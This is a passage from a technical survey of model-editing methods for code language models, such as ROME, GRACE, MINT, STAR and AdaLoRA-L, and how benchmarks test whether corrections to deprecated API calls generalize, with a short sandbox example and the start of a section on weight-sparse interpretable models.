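A team that corrects errors as it finds them has to edit the model repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that successive edits to GPT-J increasingly altered other facts until the model abruptly broke down. This happened later with MEMIT than with ROME. A revised ROME prevents the abrupt collapse but not the slow decline, according to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025). In *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models*, Jiang, Fang and colleagues (2024) trace part of the damage to step 2 of the recipe. If the search for v* runs on an already edited model, distortions from earlier edits carry over into each new one. Their method computes every v* with the original weights and changes only the weights of the most active neurons. The problem is at least as bad in code models.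 Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs* that most combinations of method and model collapsed under successive edits.

### Letting training find the change

*Fine-tuning* trains the model on the prompt and desired output, adjusting the weights by gradient descent until that output becomes likely. It doesn't require a theory of keys and values. With only a few examples, the model tends to memorize them and forget other things. *Constrained fine-tuning* therefore trains only part of the model, often one matrix, and keeps every weight within a small limit δ of its original value. As the table above shows, the constraint protected outputs about similar subjects but limited the correction, which carried over to only about half of the reworded prompts.

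A *low-rank adapter* restricts the form of the change instead of its size. The developer freezes W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter with 8 columns in B and 8 rows in A has only 65,536. ROME's edit has the same form, with one column and one row, but these are calculated with a formula. An adapter can instead be trained on hundreds of programs that contain the new call, `full_matrices=False` and the transposition of Vᴴ. It is also easy to remove, because W itself hasn't changed. But having few parameters doesn't guarantee a narrow effect, because even an adapter with a single row in A changes the result for every key that isn't perpendicular to that row.

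Another approach is to train a second network to predict good edits. MALMEN, by Tan, Zhang and Fu (2023) in *Massive Editing for Large Language Models via Meta Learning*, starts from the gradient that fine-tuning would use. For every token in the examples, the second network receives the key and the gradient for the value, and returns a more targeted change to W. During training, the researchers apply such changes to the model and score the result with

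loss = −log p(right answer to a reworded prompt) + λ × change in the output on an unrelated prompt

The second network thus learns directly to make edits that generalize and remain specific, whereas ROME's edits do so only if the keys have the right geometry.

Combining many predicted changes is harder. MEND, MALMEN's predecessor, adds them up. Suppose two keys of length 1 have a cosine of 0.9, and one needs the correction d while the other needs −d. If both changes are rank-one edits, their sum gives the first key only d − 0.9d = 0.1d, because the edits nearly cancel. MALMEN instead solves for one matrix that gives each key its own correction, using almost the same least-squares formula as MEMIT. In this example such a matrix exists, but it is ten times as large as the sum of the two edits, so it disturbs other prompts more.

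Tan and colleagues edited thousands of facts at once this way, hundreds of times as many as MEND could handle. However, the second network has to be trained before the first edit, and it learns to edit the model as it is at that point, so it may need retraining after a few rounds of edits. A later method, RLEdit, addresses this by including earlier edits in the loss, so that the second network learns to make edits in sequence (*EMSEdit*, 2025).

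### Corrections in a lookup table

*Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022) attaches a table to one layer of the model and leaves the weights unchanged. Each entry has a key, which is the activation that entered the layer on a prompt the model got wrong; a value, which is a vector that leads the model to the right output; and a radius. When a new prompt arrives, GRACE measures the distance from its activation to the nearest key. If the distance is smaller than that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output. Otherwise the layer works as before. During generation, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

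To add a correction, GRACE first compares the new key with the existing ones:

- If no existing key is close, it finds a value by gradient descent and adds an entry with a standard radius.
- If the nearest key is close and has the same right answer, it keeps the stored value and enlarges that key's radius to take in the new prompt.
- If the nearest key is close but has a different right answer, it adds an entry with a newly trained value and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

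With a distance of 0.6 in the last case, both radii would become 0.3, and no prompt could fall inside both.

The rank-one edit affects other prompts to varying degrees, but a GRACE correction applies to a prompt either fully or not at all. This makes the standard radius very important, since a larger one covers more reworded prompts but also more unrelated ones.

In a test with 1,000 successive corrections to a small question-answering model, GRACE kept a score of 0.96 out of 1 on the corrected questions. Its score on the model's original test questions fell only from 0.72 to 0.69. The table needed 137 keys, because many corrections shared an answer. On a task in which every answer was a different sentence, 1,392 corrections needed 1,341 keys. Corrections to code would probably resemble the second case, unless many prompts needed exactly the same line.

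Gu and colleagues object that such methods respond to the model's internal activity, much like a set of rules, rather than editing the model, and are inflexible in the same way. That description is fair, but for `torch.svd()` the resemblance is partly an advantage, because a developer can delete one entry without touching the others. This is much harder with 10,000 corrections in a single matrix.

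### MINT: patching single neurons in a code model

The methods so far came from research on facts and classification. Gu and colleagues designed MINT for code models, and it needs neither a subject nor a sample of ordinary text. MINT treats the matrix W as a set of columns, one for each neuron. Each neuron multiplies its column by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream. MINT makes a large change to one column, while a rank-one edit makes small changes to the columns of all active neurons.

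The developer supplies a prompt and the right continuation. MINT goes through the continuation token by token, and wherever the model's most probable token is wrong, it takes these steps:

1. It scores the neurons by combining their activations with their gradients, which shows how much each contributed to the wrong token.
2. It computes the shift from the wrong token to the right one. For each token, the final matrix of the model, run in reverse, gives a vector in the residual stream that stands for that token. The shift s is the vector for the right token minus the vector for the wrong one, scaled to a standard length.
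3. It tries out a patch on each of the ten neurons with the highest scores. The patch replaces the neuron's column r with (r + αs) / (1 + α), where α is the smallest number that makes the right token as probable as this neuron can make it.
4. It keeps the patch that best closes the gap between the two tokens' probabilities.
5. If the right token still doesn't rank first, it patches another neuron. After five it gives up and restores the original weights.

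Suppose a neuron's column is (1, 0), the shift is (0, 1) and α is 0.5. The new column is (1, 0.5) / 1.5, or about (0.67, 0.33), so the neuron now also pushes towards the right token whenever it is active. In `svd_basis`, MINT would first compare `svd` with `linalg`, then move on to the rest of the line. If the model left out `full_matrices`, that would need a separate patch.

Testing the patches in step 3 matters because the neurons that contribute most to an error aren't always the best ones to change. When Gu and colleagues relied on the scores alone, the repairs worked less well on related prompts in two of three models.

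The tests of MINT used lines of Python, assembly code and shell commands. For CodeLlama-7B, the share of tokens that matched the reference rose from 77.3 to 88.5 percent on Python and from 58.0 to 80.9 percent on shell commands. An older method, which only strengthens or weakens the activations of selected neurons, reached 79.7 and 62.4 percent. MINT needed one neuron per corrected token on average, and about 12 seconds on this model. The tests reuse the prompts whose outputs MINT had just corrected, so they measure only how well the corrections work on those prompts.

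To test generalization and specificity, the researchers wrote 450 short prompts in 15 groups. After a repair in CodeLlama, accuracy rose by 27.3 points on related prompts and changed by 5.3 points on unrelated ones. "Related" has an unusual meaning here. In one group, the model writes `=`, the repair makes it write `+`, and the test counts how many other prompts make the same switch. This measures how far a token change spreads, but in real code most of those switches would be errors. The test suits `torch.svd()` better because the replacement is correct in nearly every program.

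One of their examples is closer to a real repair. A model wrote a call to `distance.manhattan()`, which doesn't exist in SciPy, and MINT corrected it to `distance.cityblock()`. The repaired model also used the right name in a longer prompt about a forklift's workload, and it still wrote `chebyshev()` when the prompt asked for a different distance. Four prompts are too few to show how reliable the repair is.

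Li and colleagues object that MINT works on one token at a time, which makes it hard to apply to whole sequences of code. They also object that it had only been tested on models with up to 350 million parameters, but it has since been tested on CodeLlama, which is larger. The first objection is partly right. MINT can repair a sequence by patching one token after another, but it never evaluates the line as a whole, and a later patch can undo an earlier success. In one shell command, MINT corrected every wrong token, but the model then misplaced a slash that it had previously put in the right place, writing `path_to/job.sh`. Patching a neuron also affects every other prompt on which it is active, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

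MINT's successor, STAR, changes many neurons together and can correct several errors at once (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs*). It first calculates which change to W would produce the shift s. For one error, the standard solution is the simple rank-one edit. STAR takes the size of each weight's change from the standard solution and its sign from the gradient, then makes up to ten small steps. On CodeLlama, it raised the share of matching Python tokens from 76.6 to 94.7 percent, while MINT reached 82.5 percent in the same test. STAR was also 2.2 times as fast as MINT on average. Ordinary gradient descent came close when it also handled several errors together (90.9 percent against 94.9 for STAR), and the two methods tied on a newer model, OpenCoder-8B.

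STAR's gains had side effects, which the next table shows for the 450 prompts. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Method | CodeLlama: generalization | CodeLlama: specificity | StarCoder2: generalization | StarCoder2: specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINT | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Gradient descent | 0.988 | 0.039 | 0.959 | 0.336 |
| STAR | 0.925 | 0.114 | 0.929 | 0.683 |

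With the settings in this comparison, MINT's repairs affected almost nothing beyond the repaired prompt. STAR's repairs to CodeLlama spread to both related and unrelated prompts. STAR distinguished between the two much better on StarCoder2, and Gu and colleagues acknowledge that its effects vary between models. Limiting STAR to selected layers produced more even results on CodeLlama, 0.459 and 0.586.

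### Why edits to code reach too few prompts or too many

Li and colleagues built a larger test, CLMEEval, to compare the editing methods on code. For code generation, it has 21,055 short requests from Stack Overflow, each with a Python snippet as the right answer. To test generalization, the researchers used a language model to reword every request. Of 100 rewordings checked by hand, 95 kept the same meaning. To test specificity, they chose the five most similar requests from about 105,000 others. An output counts only if it matches the expected text exactly. The table shows the percentages for CodeLlama-7B.

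| Method | Effectiveness | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.02 | 94.96 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 4.79 | 0.53 | 68.58 |
| ROME | 48.23 | 37.84 | 0.03 |
| MEMIT | 8.21 | 11.73 | 0.00 |
| MALMEN | 1.14 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| GRACE | 93.67 | 0.03 | 92.89 |

GRACE corrected the output for nearly every request and changed almost no unrelated outputs, but it almost never gave the corrected answer when a request was reworded. ROME's corrections carried over to more than a third of the reworded requests, but it changed almost all unrelated outputs. The attached-memory method that Lin and colleagues tested had the same weakness as GRACE on reworded requests.

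To find out why, Li and colleagues measured distances between the activations that GRACE uses as keys. These distances did not reliably reflect meaning. The distances from original requests to reworded ones overlapped heavily with the distances to unrelated ones, so no radius could fully separate the two kinds. In one example, the unrelated request was closer than the reworded one. The standard radius of 1 excluded nearly all prompts of both kinds, which explains GRACE's high specificity and its failure to generalize. A much larger radius would have included both kinds.

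The same overlap would make ROME fail in the opposite way. A rank-one edit has no cut-off, so if the keys of reworded and unrelated requests are equally similar to the edited request's key, the correction affects both equally. This fits ROME's scores, though the researchers measured the distances in layer 27, which GRACE used, and ROME edited layer 5. ROME's edits may also have damaged the model's writing in general, since its outputs for unrelated requests afterwards had almost no phrases in common with the originals. The choice of layer may also have contributed. Hase and colleagues found that it largely determines an edit's success, and Li and colleagues took the layers for all three code models from earlier work on Llama 2. On CodeQwen, ROME's effectiveness was only 3.42 percent, while constrained fine-tuning reached 68.40 percent.

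Their remedy, A-GRACE, changes how GRACE measures similarity. It averages the activations of all tokens in the prompt, where GRACE uses only the last token, and passes the average through a small encoder. They train the encoder on pairs of prompts. For a pair at distance d, the loss is

- d² if one prompt is a rewording of the other;
- (m − d)² if the prompts are unrelated and closer than a margin m, and 0 if they are further apart.

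With the margin of 1.3 used for code generation, an unrelated pair at a distance of 0.5 has a loss of 0.64, so training pushes the two apart. A reworded pair at the same distance has a loss of 0.25, so training pulls them together.

On CodeLlama, generalization rose from 0.03 to 64.54 percent while effectiveness stayed at about 94 percent. Neither the average nor the encoder helped on its own. But specificity fell from 92.89 to 37.46 percent, so most of the similar but unrelated requests no longer got their original answer. The encoder had moved these requests inside the radius along with many rewordings. Li and colleagues conclude that A-GRACE improves generalization without a significant decline elsewhere, but the fall in specificity contradicts this.

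Their conclusion does hold for the benchmark's other task, in which the model describes existing code. Generalization rose from 11.46 to 97.05 percent, while specificity fell only slightly, from 91.85 to 91.15 percent. The "reworded" inputs were the same functions with renamed variables, which are probably much easier to recognize than a request in new words. The researchers also chose the final encoder by its results on the test set, so the scores for both tasks may be somewhat too high.

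The start of `svd_basis(points)` is code, and A-GRACE handled changes like renaming `points` to `data_points` well. A developer could train the encoder on renamed versions of the function, using similar functions that don't need a decomposition as the unrelated examples. The `PCA` function, which is structured differently, would be harder because the encoder would have to place it near `svd_basis` while keeping other point-cloud functions away.

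## Testing whether an edit holds in new programs

An edited model that writes `torch.linalg.svd()` on the prompt used for the edit may still write `torch.svd()` in other programs, or may no longer write working programs. To detect either failure, researchers have to test the model on new prompts and check the outputs by comparing them with a reference text or running them.

### Comparing text and running code

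Comparing text is quick and needs no test cases. Lin and colleagues used this method for EDAPIBench, the benchmark that contains the `svd_basis` example. Besides checking for the right function and the exact line, as described earlier, they compute two scores of textual overlap. They used only single lines because tests for more than 3,000 prompts would be hard to standardize, and because a prompt often contains too little of the program for the model to infer the rest.

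All these measures can mislead. The line `u, s, vh = torch.linalg.svd(A, full_matrices=False)` does the same thing as a reference line with capitalized variable names, but doesn't match it. A line with the right function can still pass Vᴴ to code that expects V. Overlap scores barely rise when an edit corrects the function. On programs unlike the edited one, the best of the ten editing methods raised the share of Qwen2.5-Coder's lines with the right function from 2.6 to 71.4 percent, but the ROUGE-L score, which measures the longest sequence of tokens that two lines share in the same order, rose only from 62.9 to 64.2.

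Running the program avoids these problems, but a program can pass its tests without using the function that the edit was about. For example, the columns of V are also the eigenvectors of AᵀA, so a model could avoid both SVD functions by calling `torch.linalg.eigh(A.T @ A)`. The program might be good, but it couldn't be used to judge whether the edit worked.

The test therefore has to record which functions the program calls as well as check its final output. *NovelAPIBench* wraps the target function in a monitor that logs every call. It compares the type, shape and checksum of the returned values with those in a reference solution, or compares the arguments if the returned values are uninformative. This catches a program that bypasses the function, which a test of the final output alone could miss. However, *NovelAPIBench* doesn't compare the final output, so it could miss an error made after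 a correct call, such as a missing transposition.

*Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) uses tests that only a program with the new interface can pass. It checks for side effects by measuring whether the model still solves HumanEval problems. Lin and colleagues consider that kind of check too indirect and recommend testing whether the model still calls other functions correctly. HumanEval's short problems would be unlikely to show that a model had forgotten how to use pandas.

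### Invented changes in a sandbox

Chhetri and colleagues ran the programs. They also invented the changes to the functions, so that no model could have learned the new versions in training. There are 140 such changes, of five kinds:

| Kind of change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New name | `tuple(items)` | `create_tuple(items)` |
| Added optional argument | `all(items)` | `all(items, strict=False)` |
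| Added required argument | `heappush(heap, item)` | `heappush(heap, item, log)` |
| Swapped arguments | `isinstance(x, int)` | `isinstance(int, x)` |
| Different return value | `max(nums)` returns a number | `max(nums)` returns a number and its index |

The benchmark has 2,040 pairs, each with a programming problem and a function, taken from HumanEval, MBPP and the harder APPS. Of these, 469 supply the edits, 647 test the changed functions on new problems, and 924 test functions that did not change. A sandbox replaces the original functions with the changed ones and runs each program in a fresh Python interpreter. It first checks that the syntax is valid and the calls match the changed interface, then runs the unit tests.

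The researchers tried seven editing methods on CodeLlama, CodeQwen1.5 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters. The methods were constrained fine-tuning, GRACE, A-GRACE, MALMEN, ROME, MEMIT and PMET. PMET is related to MEMIT and is designed to keep information from the attention part out of its edits to the feed-forward weights. The researchers counted a problem as solved if at least one of five programs passed.

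Models edited once with constrained fine-tuning, GRACE or A-GRACE solved 62 to 69 percent of the new problems with a changed function, depending on the model. Those edited with ROME, MEMIT or PMET solved 23 to 65 percent. The unedited models had solved all of the problems with unchanged functions. After the edit, models solved 80 to 94 percent of these with the first three methods and 28 to 91 percent with the other three.

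The unedited models achieved that baseline with the original functions, and Chhetri and colleagues report no score for them in the changed sandbox. An unedited model could still pass there if it avoided the changed function or if an added argument was optional. Constrained fine-tuning, GRACE and A-GRACE scored almost the same on CodeLlama (63, 64 and 62 percent), as one would expect if all three edits rarely affected new prompts. The true gain from these edits could be much smaller than the scores suggest, or even zero.

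In one example that fits this reading, the model has to count the ones in a number's binary form, and the edit adds a required argument to Python's `bin(n)`. CodeLlama still wrote the old `bin(n)` in an otherwise correct function after being edited with constrained fine-tuning, GRACE, A-GRACE or MALMEN. After ROME, it wrote a function with no body. After MEMIT or PMET, it wrote fragments that Python could not parse.

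To separate such failures, the researchers split the pass rate P into two factors. C is the share of problems with at least one program that gets through the first check, and Q is the share of those that are then solved, so P = C × Q. Each factor's part in the change from before (0) to after (1) is

part due to C = (C₁ − C₀) × (Q₀ + Q₁) / 2

part due to Q = (Q₁ − Q₀) × (C₀ + C₁) / 2

For GRACE on CodeLlama, C fell from 1 to 0.74 and P from 1 to 0.64, so Q fell from 1 to about 0.865. The fall in C, the pass rate on the first check, accounts for 0.24 of the 0.36 drop in P, or two thirds, and the fall in Q accounts for the other 0.12. Chhetri and colleagues conclude that edited models write more structurally broken code for problems with a changed function. But the first check also rejects calls that don't fit the new interface, so a well-formed program that still calls the old `bin(n)` fails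 it too. With GRACE, CodeLlama passed this check on every unrelated problem, so it could probably still write well-formed code and just hadn't learned the change. With MEMIT, it passed on only 66 percent of the unrelated problems, which does indicate damage.

### Adoption and workarounds

Chhetri and colleagues then divided the successes. A problem counts as *adoption* if at least one passing program uses the changed function correctly, and as a *workaround* if some program passes but none of the passing ones does so. They restricted this analysis to problems on which the unedited model had used the function itself. Otherwise, a model that had always solved the problem another way would seem to be avoiding the edit. The results for CodeLlama are:

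| Method | Solved | By adoption | By workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| GRACE | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.28 |
| A-GRACE | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| MALMEN | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| MEMIT | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| PMET | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| ROME | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

GRACE solved 41 percent of the problems but used the new interface on only 13 percent. Its pass rate is more than twice MEMIT's, but the two methods used the new interface at similar rates. The researchers write that solutions working around the new interface outnumbered those using it for every method and model, but their own figures for MEMIT contradict this. On DeepSeek-Coder, GRACE's successes were evenly split between the two kinds of solution, at 19 percent of the problems each.

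Some workarounds make the program worse. In one problem, the edit made `math.sqrt()` return a tuple, and the program had to add up a number's odd factors. The model edited with PMET wrote a program that tried every integer up to the number itself instead of stopping at the square root. In another problem, the program had to recognize primes among numbers of up to a hundred digits. The original solution used a fast test that drew random numbers, but the edited model used trial division, which is far too slow for numbers that large. Both programs passed because the test inputs were small.

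A model can adopt an edit and still write a program that doesn't work. After an edit with MALMEN, CodeQwen correctly took the first element of the changed `pow()`'s output, but it computed the exponent from the number of digits instead of the digits themselves.

### Problems without a way around

The clearest way to test whether the model has adopted the function is to give it a problem that requires it. Such problems are hard to find in Python because most operations have several equivalents. Chhetri and colleagues wrote prompts that require a particular library and checked by hand that nothing else in that library would solve the problem.

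No method solved more than 20 percent of these problems on any model, and MEMIT solved none. The unedited models, using the original functions, had solved 40 percent (CodeLlama), 70 percent (CodeQwen) and 80 percent (DeepSeek-Coder).

The test is small, though, with five edits and two new problems for each, so each solved problem adds 10 percentage points to the score. One of the edits adds an optional argument to `torch.cuda.device_count()`, which leaves the old call valid. A model that had learned nothing from the edits could therefore solve both problems for that function and score 0.20. The result suggests that the edits mostly failed to carry over, but it is too coarse to rank the methods.

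### One edit after another

A team would keep editing its model as libraries change. Chhetri and colleagues repeated the tests with edits that accumulate in the same model. The table gives the share of problems CodeLlama solved.

| Method | Changed function, one edit | Changed function, successive edits | Unchanged functions, one edit | Unchanged functions, successive edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
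| Constrained fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| GRACE | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| A-GRACE | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| MALMEN | 0.44 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.00 |
| PMET | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.47 | 0.00 |
| ROME | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |

MALMEN, MEMIT, PMET and ROME fell to zero on all three models. After editing with PMET, CodeQwen wrote only `defdefdef...`. Python accepts this as a variable name, so all of these programs passed the first check, but none passed the tests. A-GRACE collapsed on two models, but on CodeQwen it still scored 0.61 for changed functions and 0.95 for unchanged ones.

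GRACE was the exception, with 0.52 to 0.58 on changed functions and 0.81 to 0.95 on unchanged ones across the three models. This is only a partial success, because GRACE's edits have a narrow reach, which protects unrelated outputs but also limits how far a correction spreads. The test did not separate programs that adopted the correction from programs that worked around it, so GRACE's score may mostly reflect an intact model still writing its old programs.

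### AdaLoRA and real deprecated functions

EDAPIBench tests real replacements for 82 deprecated functions from eight Python libraries. It has 1,401 prompts for Qwen2.5-Coder, 905 for CodeGemma and 1,072 for DeepSeek-Coder. Lin and colleagues tried the seven methods above, plus AlphaEdit, LoRA and AdaLoRA.

LoRA, the low-rank adapter described earlier, is applied here to the attention matrices in every layer. AdaLoRA does the same but gives more of the trainable parameters to the matrices that matter most for the correction. AdaLoRA had the best portability but disturbed half of the unrelated prompts. On all three models, it wrote the right function on at least 98 percent of the edited prompts and in 58.0 to 74.2 percent of the different programs. Ordinary LoRA did far worse, and kept the original function on less than 9 percent of the unrelated prompts. Lin and colleagues blame the even distribution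 of LoRA's parameters, but both methods used the same high learning rate, which may not have suited LoRA.

AdaLoRA-L is the researchers' version that leaves the shared layers alone. It chooses the layers to edit as follows:

1. For each prompt, it computes the loss on the tokens of the new function's name and the gradient of that loss for every editable weight.
2. It scores each layer by the average of its squared gradients, so a layer with the gradients 0.1 and 0.3 scores (0.01 + 0.09) / 2 = 0.05.
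3. It averages the scores over all prompts that need the same function.
4. It freezes the layers that score high for every function, and trains those that score high mainly for the function it has to correct.

Suppose one layer scores about 0.05 for every function, and another scores 0.04 for `torch.linalg.svd()` and close to zero for the rest. AdaLoRA-L would leave the first layer unchanged and edit the second. It froze eight of Qwen2.5-Coder's 36 layers and edited eight others.

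With AdaLoRA-L, the share of unrelated prompts that kept their function was 88.1 percent in Qwen2.5-Coder, 85.8 percent in CodeGemma and 80.0 percent in DeepSeek-Coder. Even unedited, DeepSeek-Coder reproduced its own earlier choice only 86.4 percent of the time, so the edits explain only part of its shortfall. Qwen2.5-Coder also kept nearly all of its general ability, solving 46.9 percent of HumanEval before the edits and 46.3 percent after AdaLoRA-L, compared with 36.6 percent after AdaLoRA. Scoring the layers took one to three minutes per model, and each edit then took about four seconds.

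Lin and colleagues interpret the selected layers as storing the model's knowledge of a particular function. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because they did not compare these layers with an equal number chosen at random. Editing fewer layers might protect unrelated outputs regardless of which layers are chosen. Freezing more layers also lowered portability, and they attribute this to a need for general knowledge in unfamiliar programs. That explanation is incomplete, because AdaLoRA-L edits far fewer layers than AdaLoRA but had better portability on every model.

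### Replacing the call in the output

An edit also has to be worth more than a simple substitution. Wang and colleagues proposed REPLACEAPI, which works on the output and needs only a list of old functions and their replacements:

1. The model completes the code as usual.
2. A checker looks for a deprecated call.
3. If it finds one, it deletes the call and everything after it, and inserts the name of the new function.
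4. The model continues from there and writes the arguments.

REPLACEAPI would change `U, S, V = torch.svd(A)` to `U, S, V = torch.linalg.svd` and have the model continue from there. The model might then add `full_matrices=False`, but the name `V` has already been written. In Wang and colleagues' tests, REPLACEAPI removed more than 85 percent of the deprecated calls on every open model. Inserting an instruction to use the new function worked less well.

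Lin and colleagues compared it with the two editing methods. The results for Qwen2.5-Coder, in percent, are:

| Test | AdaLoRA | AdaLoRA-L | REPLACEAPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompts: right function | 98.1 | 98.2 | 97.8 |
| Edited prompts: whole line matches | 60.4 | 63.9 | 22.8 |
| Reworded prompts: right function | 89.5 | 90.8 | 84.4 |
| Different programs: right function | 71.4 | 74.3 | 97.2 |
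| Different programs: whole line matches | 11.7 | 21.4 | 22.8 |
| Unrelated prompts: same function | 49.2 | 88.1 | 99.2 |

REPLACEAPI did much better on different programs, because a text search finds the old call wherever it occurs. It fell short of 100 percent partly because the model sometimes altered the inserted name, for instance from `torch.linalg.eig` to `torch.linalg.eigvalsh`. It scored lower on reworded prompts because the model did not generate the old call for a few of them, so there was nothing to replace.

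On the edited prompts, AdaLoRA-L matched the whole line far more often than REPLACEAPI, 63.9 against 22.8 percent. Lin and colleagues infer that editing teaches the model to write correct arguments, while REPLACEAPI mainly corrects the name. But those lines were the training targets, so the model could have memorized them. On different programs, REPLACEAPI matched slightly more lines than AdaLoRA-L on Qwen2.5-Coder (22.8 against 21.4 percent), and also led on CodeGemma (22.7 against 17.1) and DeepSeek-Coder (14.2 against 10.3), though only the DeepSeek-Coder difference is statistically significant. These results provide no evidence that the edit taught the model more about arguments than it already knew.

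AdaLoRA-L is still faster than REPLACEAPI. On Qwen2.5-Coder, the edited model took 1.56 seconds per prompt, compared with 3.31 for REPLACEAPI. The difference matters in an editor that suggests code as someone types, but much less for an agent that works for several minutes.

### Why the two studies leave different impressions

Chhetri and colleagues conclude that current editing methods are not suitable for updating function calls, while Lin and colleagues recommend one. Much of this disagreement comes from AdaLoRA, which Chhetri and colleagues did not test. The studies mostly agree on the methods they both tested. Qwen2.5-Coder used the right function in different programs only 2.8 percent of the time after editing with GRACE, 4.4 percent with ROME and 4.8 percent with MEMIT.

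The tasks also differ. An EDAPIBench prompt stops just before the call, so the model only has to complete one line, and a correct name is enough for the main score. In the sandbox, the model writes a whole function from a description. It can avoid the changed call in many ways, and it also has to get the rest of the code right.

The replacements in EDAPIBench are real functions that already existed when developers collected the training data for Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeGemma, so an edit may only need to make a familiar call more likely. A model can't already favor an invented function such as `create_tuple()`, so an edit has to supply both the name and its use. Lin and colleagues call invented changes unrealistic. Chhetri and colleagues reply that with real changes, nobody can tell what the model learned from the edit and what it knew before. Both points are fair. Real replacements are the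 better guide for `torch.svd()`, while invented ones are closer to the case of a function released last week.

*NovelAPIBench* uses real functions that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could not use correctly without help, and it runs the generated programs. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model on two tasks for each function and tested it on a third. After ten passes through the data, the model solved 97.4 percent of the training tasks but only 19.5 percent of the new ones. A model trained on other functions solved 1.9 percent of the new tasks, so training on the tested functions did help. But the untrained model solved 65.6 percent when it had the documentation in its prompt. A model can therefore score high on the edited prompts and still fail on most new programs, even when the functions are real.

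### Editing for robustness to wording

An edit can also aim to make the model less sensitive to how someone phrases a request. *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which CodeLlama has to compute 2ⁿ modulo p. The model correctly wrote `pow(2, n, p)`, but when the request contained the typos "mmodulo" and "numerixs", it wrote `(n * 2) % p`.

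Their method, CREME, needs one pair of prompts, a clean one and a faulty one. It runs the faulty prompt repeatedly, each time replacing the activations at one layer with those from the clean prompt, and tests the resulting programs. The layer's score is

recovery = (pass rate with replacement − pass rate of faulty prompt) / (pass rate of clean prompt − pass rate of faulty prompt)

CREME then trains one feed-forward matrix in the best layer. The loss is the squared distance between the activations for the two prompts, plus 0.1 times the distance the clean prompt's activations have moved since training began. This loss needs no reference program, which suits code because many different programs can be correct.

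The researchers edited the model using one prompt and tested it on others with the same kind of fault. On HumanEval prompts with typos and missing letters, the edit raised CodeLlama's pass rate from 22.0 to 30.4 percent, compared with 60.0 percent on the clean prompts. Across 20 kinds of fault, an edit recovered about 30 percent of the lost performance on average, but only 16 percent for reworded sentences. The edits changed results on clean prompts by less than one percentage point.

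These figures come from prompts chosen because the fault had lowered their pass rate by at least 30 points. Some of those drops were probably due to chance in sampling and would have shrunk in a second run without any edit. Locating the layer also helped less than one might expect, since the edit kept about four fifths of its effect when applied to a randomly chosen middle layer. Hase and colleagues raised similar doubts about tracing.

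CREME wouldn't correct `torch.svd()`, since the model writes that call on clean prompts too. After another edit has corrected one version of `svd_basis`, CREME could help by bringing the activations for other versions closer to those for the corrected one. Liu and colleagues did not try this, and their weak result on reworded sentences suggests that any benefit would be modest.

### A procedure for accepting an edit

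For `torch.svd()`, a developer can build the sandbox in a few lines. The old function raises an error, and the new one counts its calls:

```
calls = 0
new_svd = torch.linalg.svd

def counted_svd(*args, **kwargs):
    global calls
    calls += 1
    return new_svd(*args, **kwargs)

def removed(*args, **kwargs):
    raise RuntimeError("torch.svd has been removed")

torch.linalg.svd = counted_svd
torch.svd = removed
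torch.Tensor.svd = removed
```

The last line is there because PyTorch also lets programs write `A.svd()`. The developer can then decide on the edit in these steps:

1. Collect prompts that played no part in the edit or in the choice of its settings. Include reworded versions of the edited prompt and different programs, such as `PCA`, that need the same function. A hundred are far better than ten, where one lucky program moves the score by 10 points.
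2. Run the unedited model on them in the same sandbox. Its score is the baseline.
3. Run the edited model and sort its programs into adoptions, workarounds and failures. Use points along a known line to check the main axis, and more rows than columns to check the shapes.
4. Compare both models on similar prompts that don't need the function, and on a general set such as HumanEval. Run the unedited model twice, to see how much its outputs vary without any edit.
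5. Test REPLACEAPI and a prompt with the documentation on the same programs. Reject the edit if either does as well at an acceptable speed.
6. Keep the original weights, and repeat the tests for all earlier corrections after every new edit.

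## Training models whose code circuits can be read

Steering and editing both change a model whose computations nobody can fully follow. Another approach is to train a code model whose computations people can follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with small models trained on Python. They looked for *circuits*, small sets of connected components that together carry out one behaviour. They found a few that a person can read step by step, and one of these led them to a bug that ordinary models also have.

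### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero and each neuron connects to thousands of others. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, describes an alternative network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections. To train such a network, Gao and colleagues kept the weights with the largest magnitude in every matrix after each update and set the rest to zero. For example, if two weights may stay in the row (0.9, −0.1, 0.05, −0.7), it becomes (0.9, 0, 0, −0.7).

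Training began with all the weights in use and gradually set more of them to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. With so few connections, a model cannot easily spread a concept over many numbers, so this *weight sparsity* works against superposition. Researchers call ordinary models *dense*.

The models are small. Most have eight layers, a vocabulary of about 2,000 tokens and a context window of 256 tokens. They were trained on Python code that two OpenAI models generated, much of it deliberately simple and repetitive.

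### Pruning a model down to one choice

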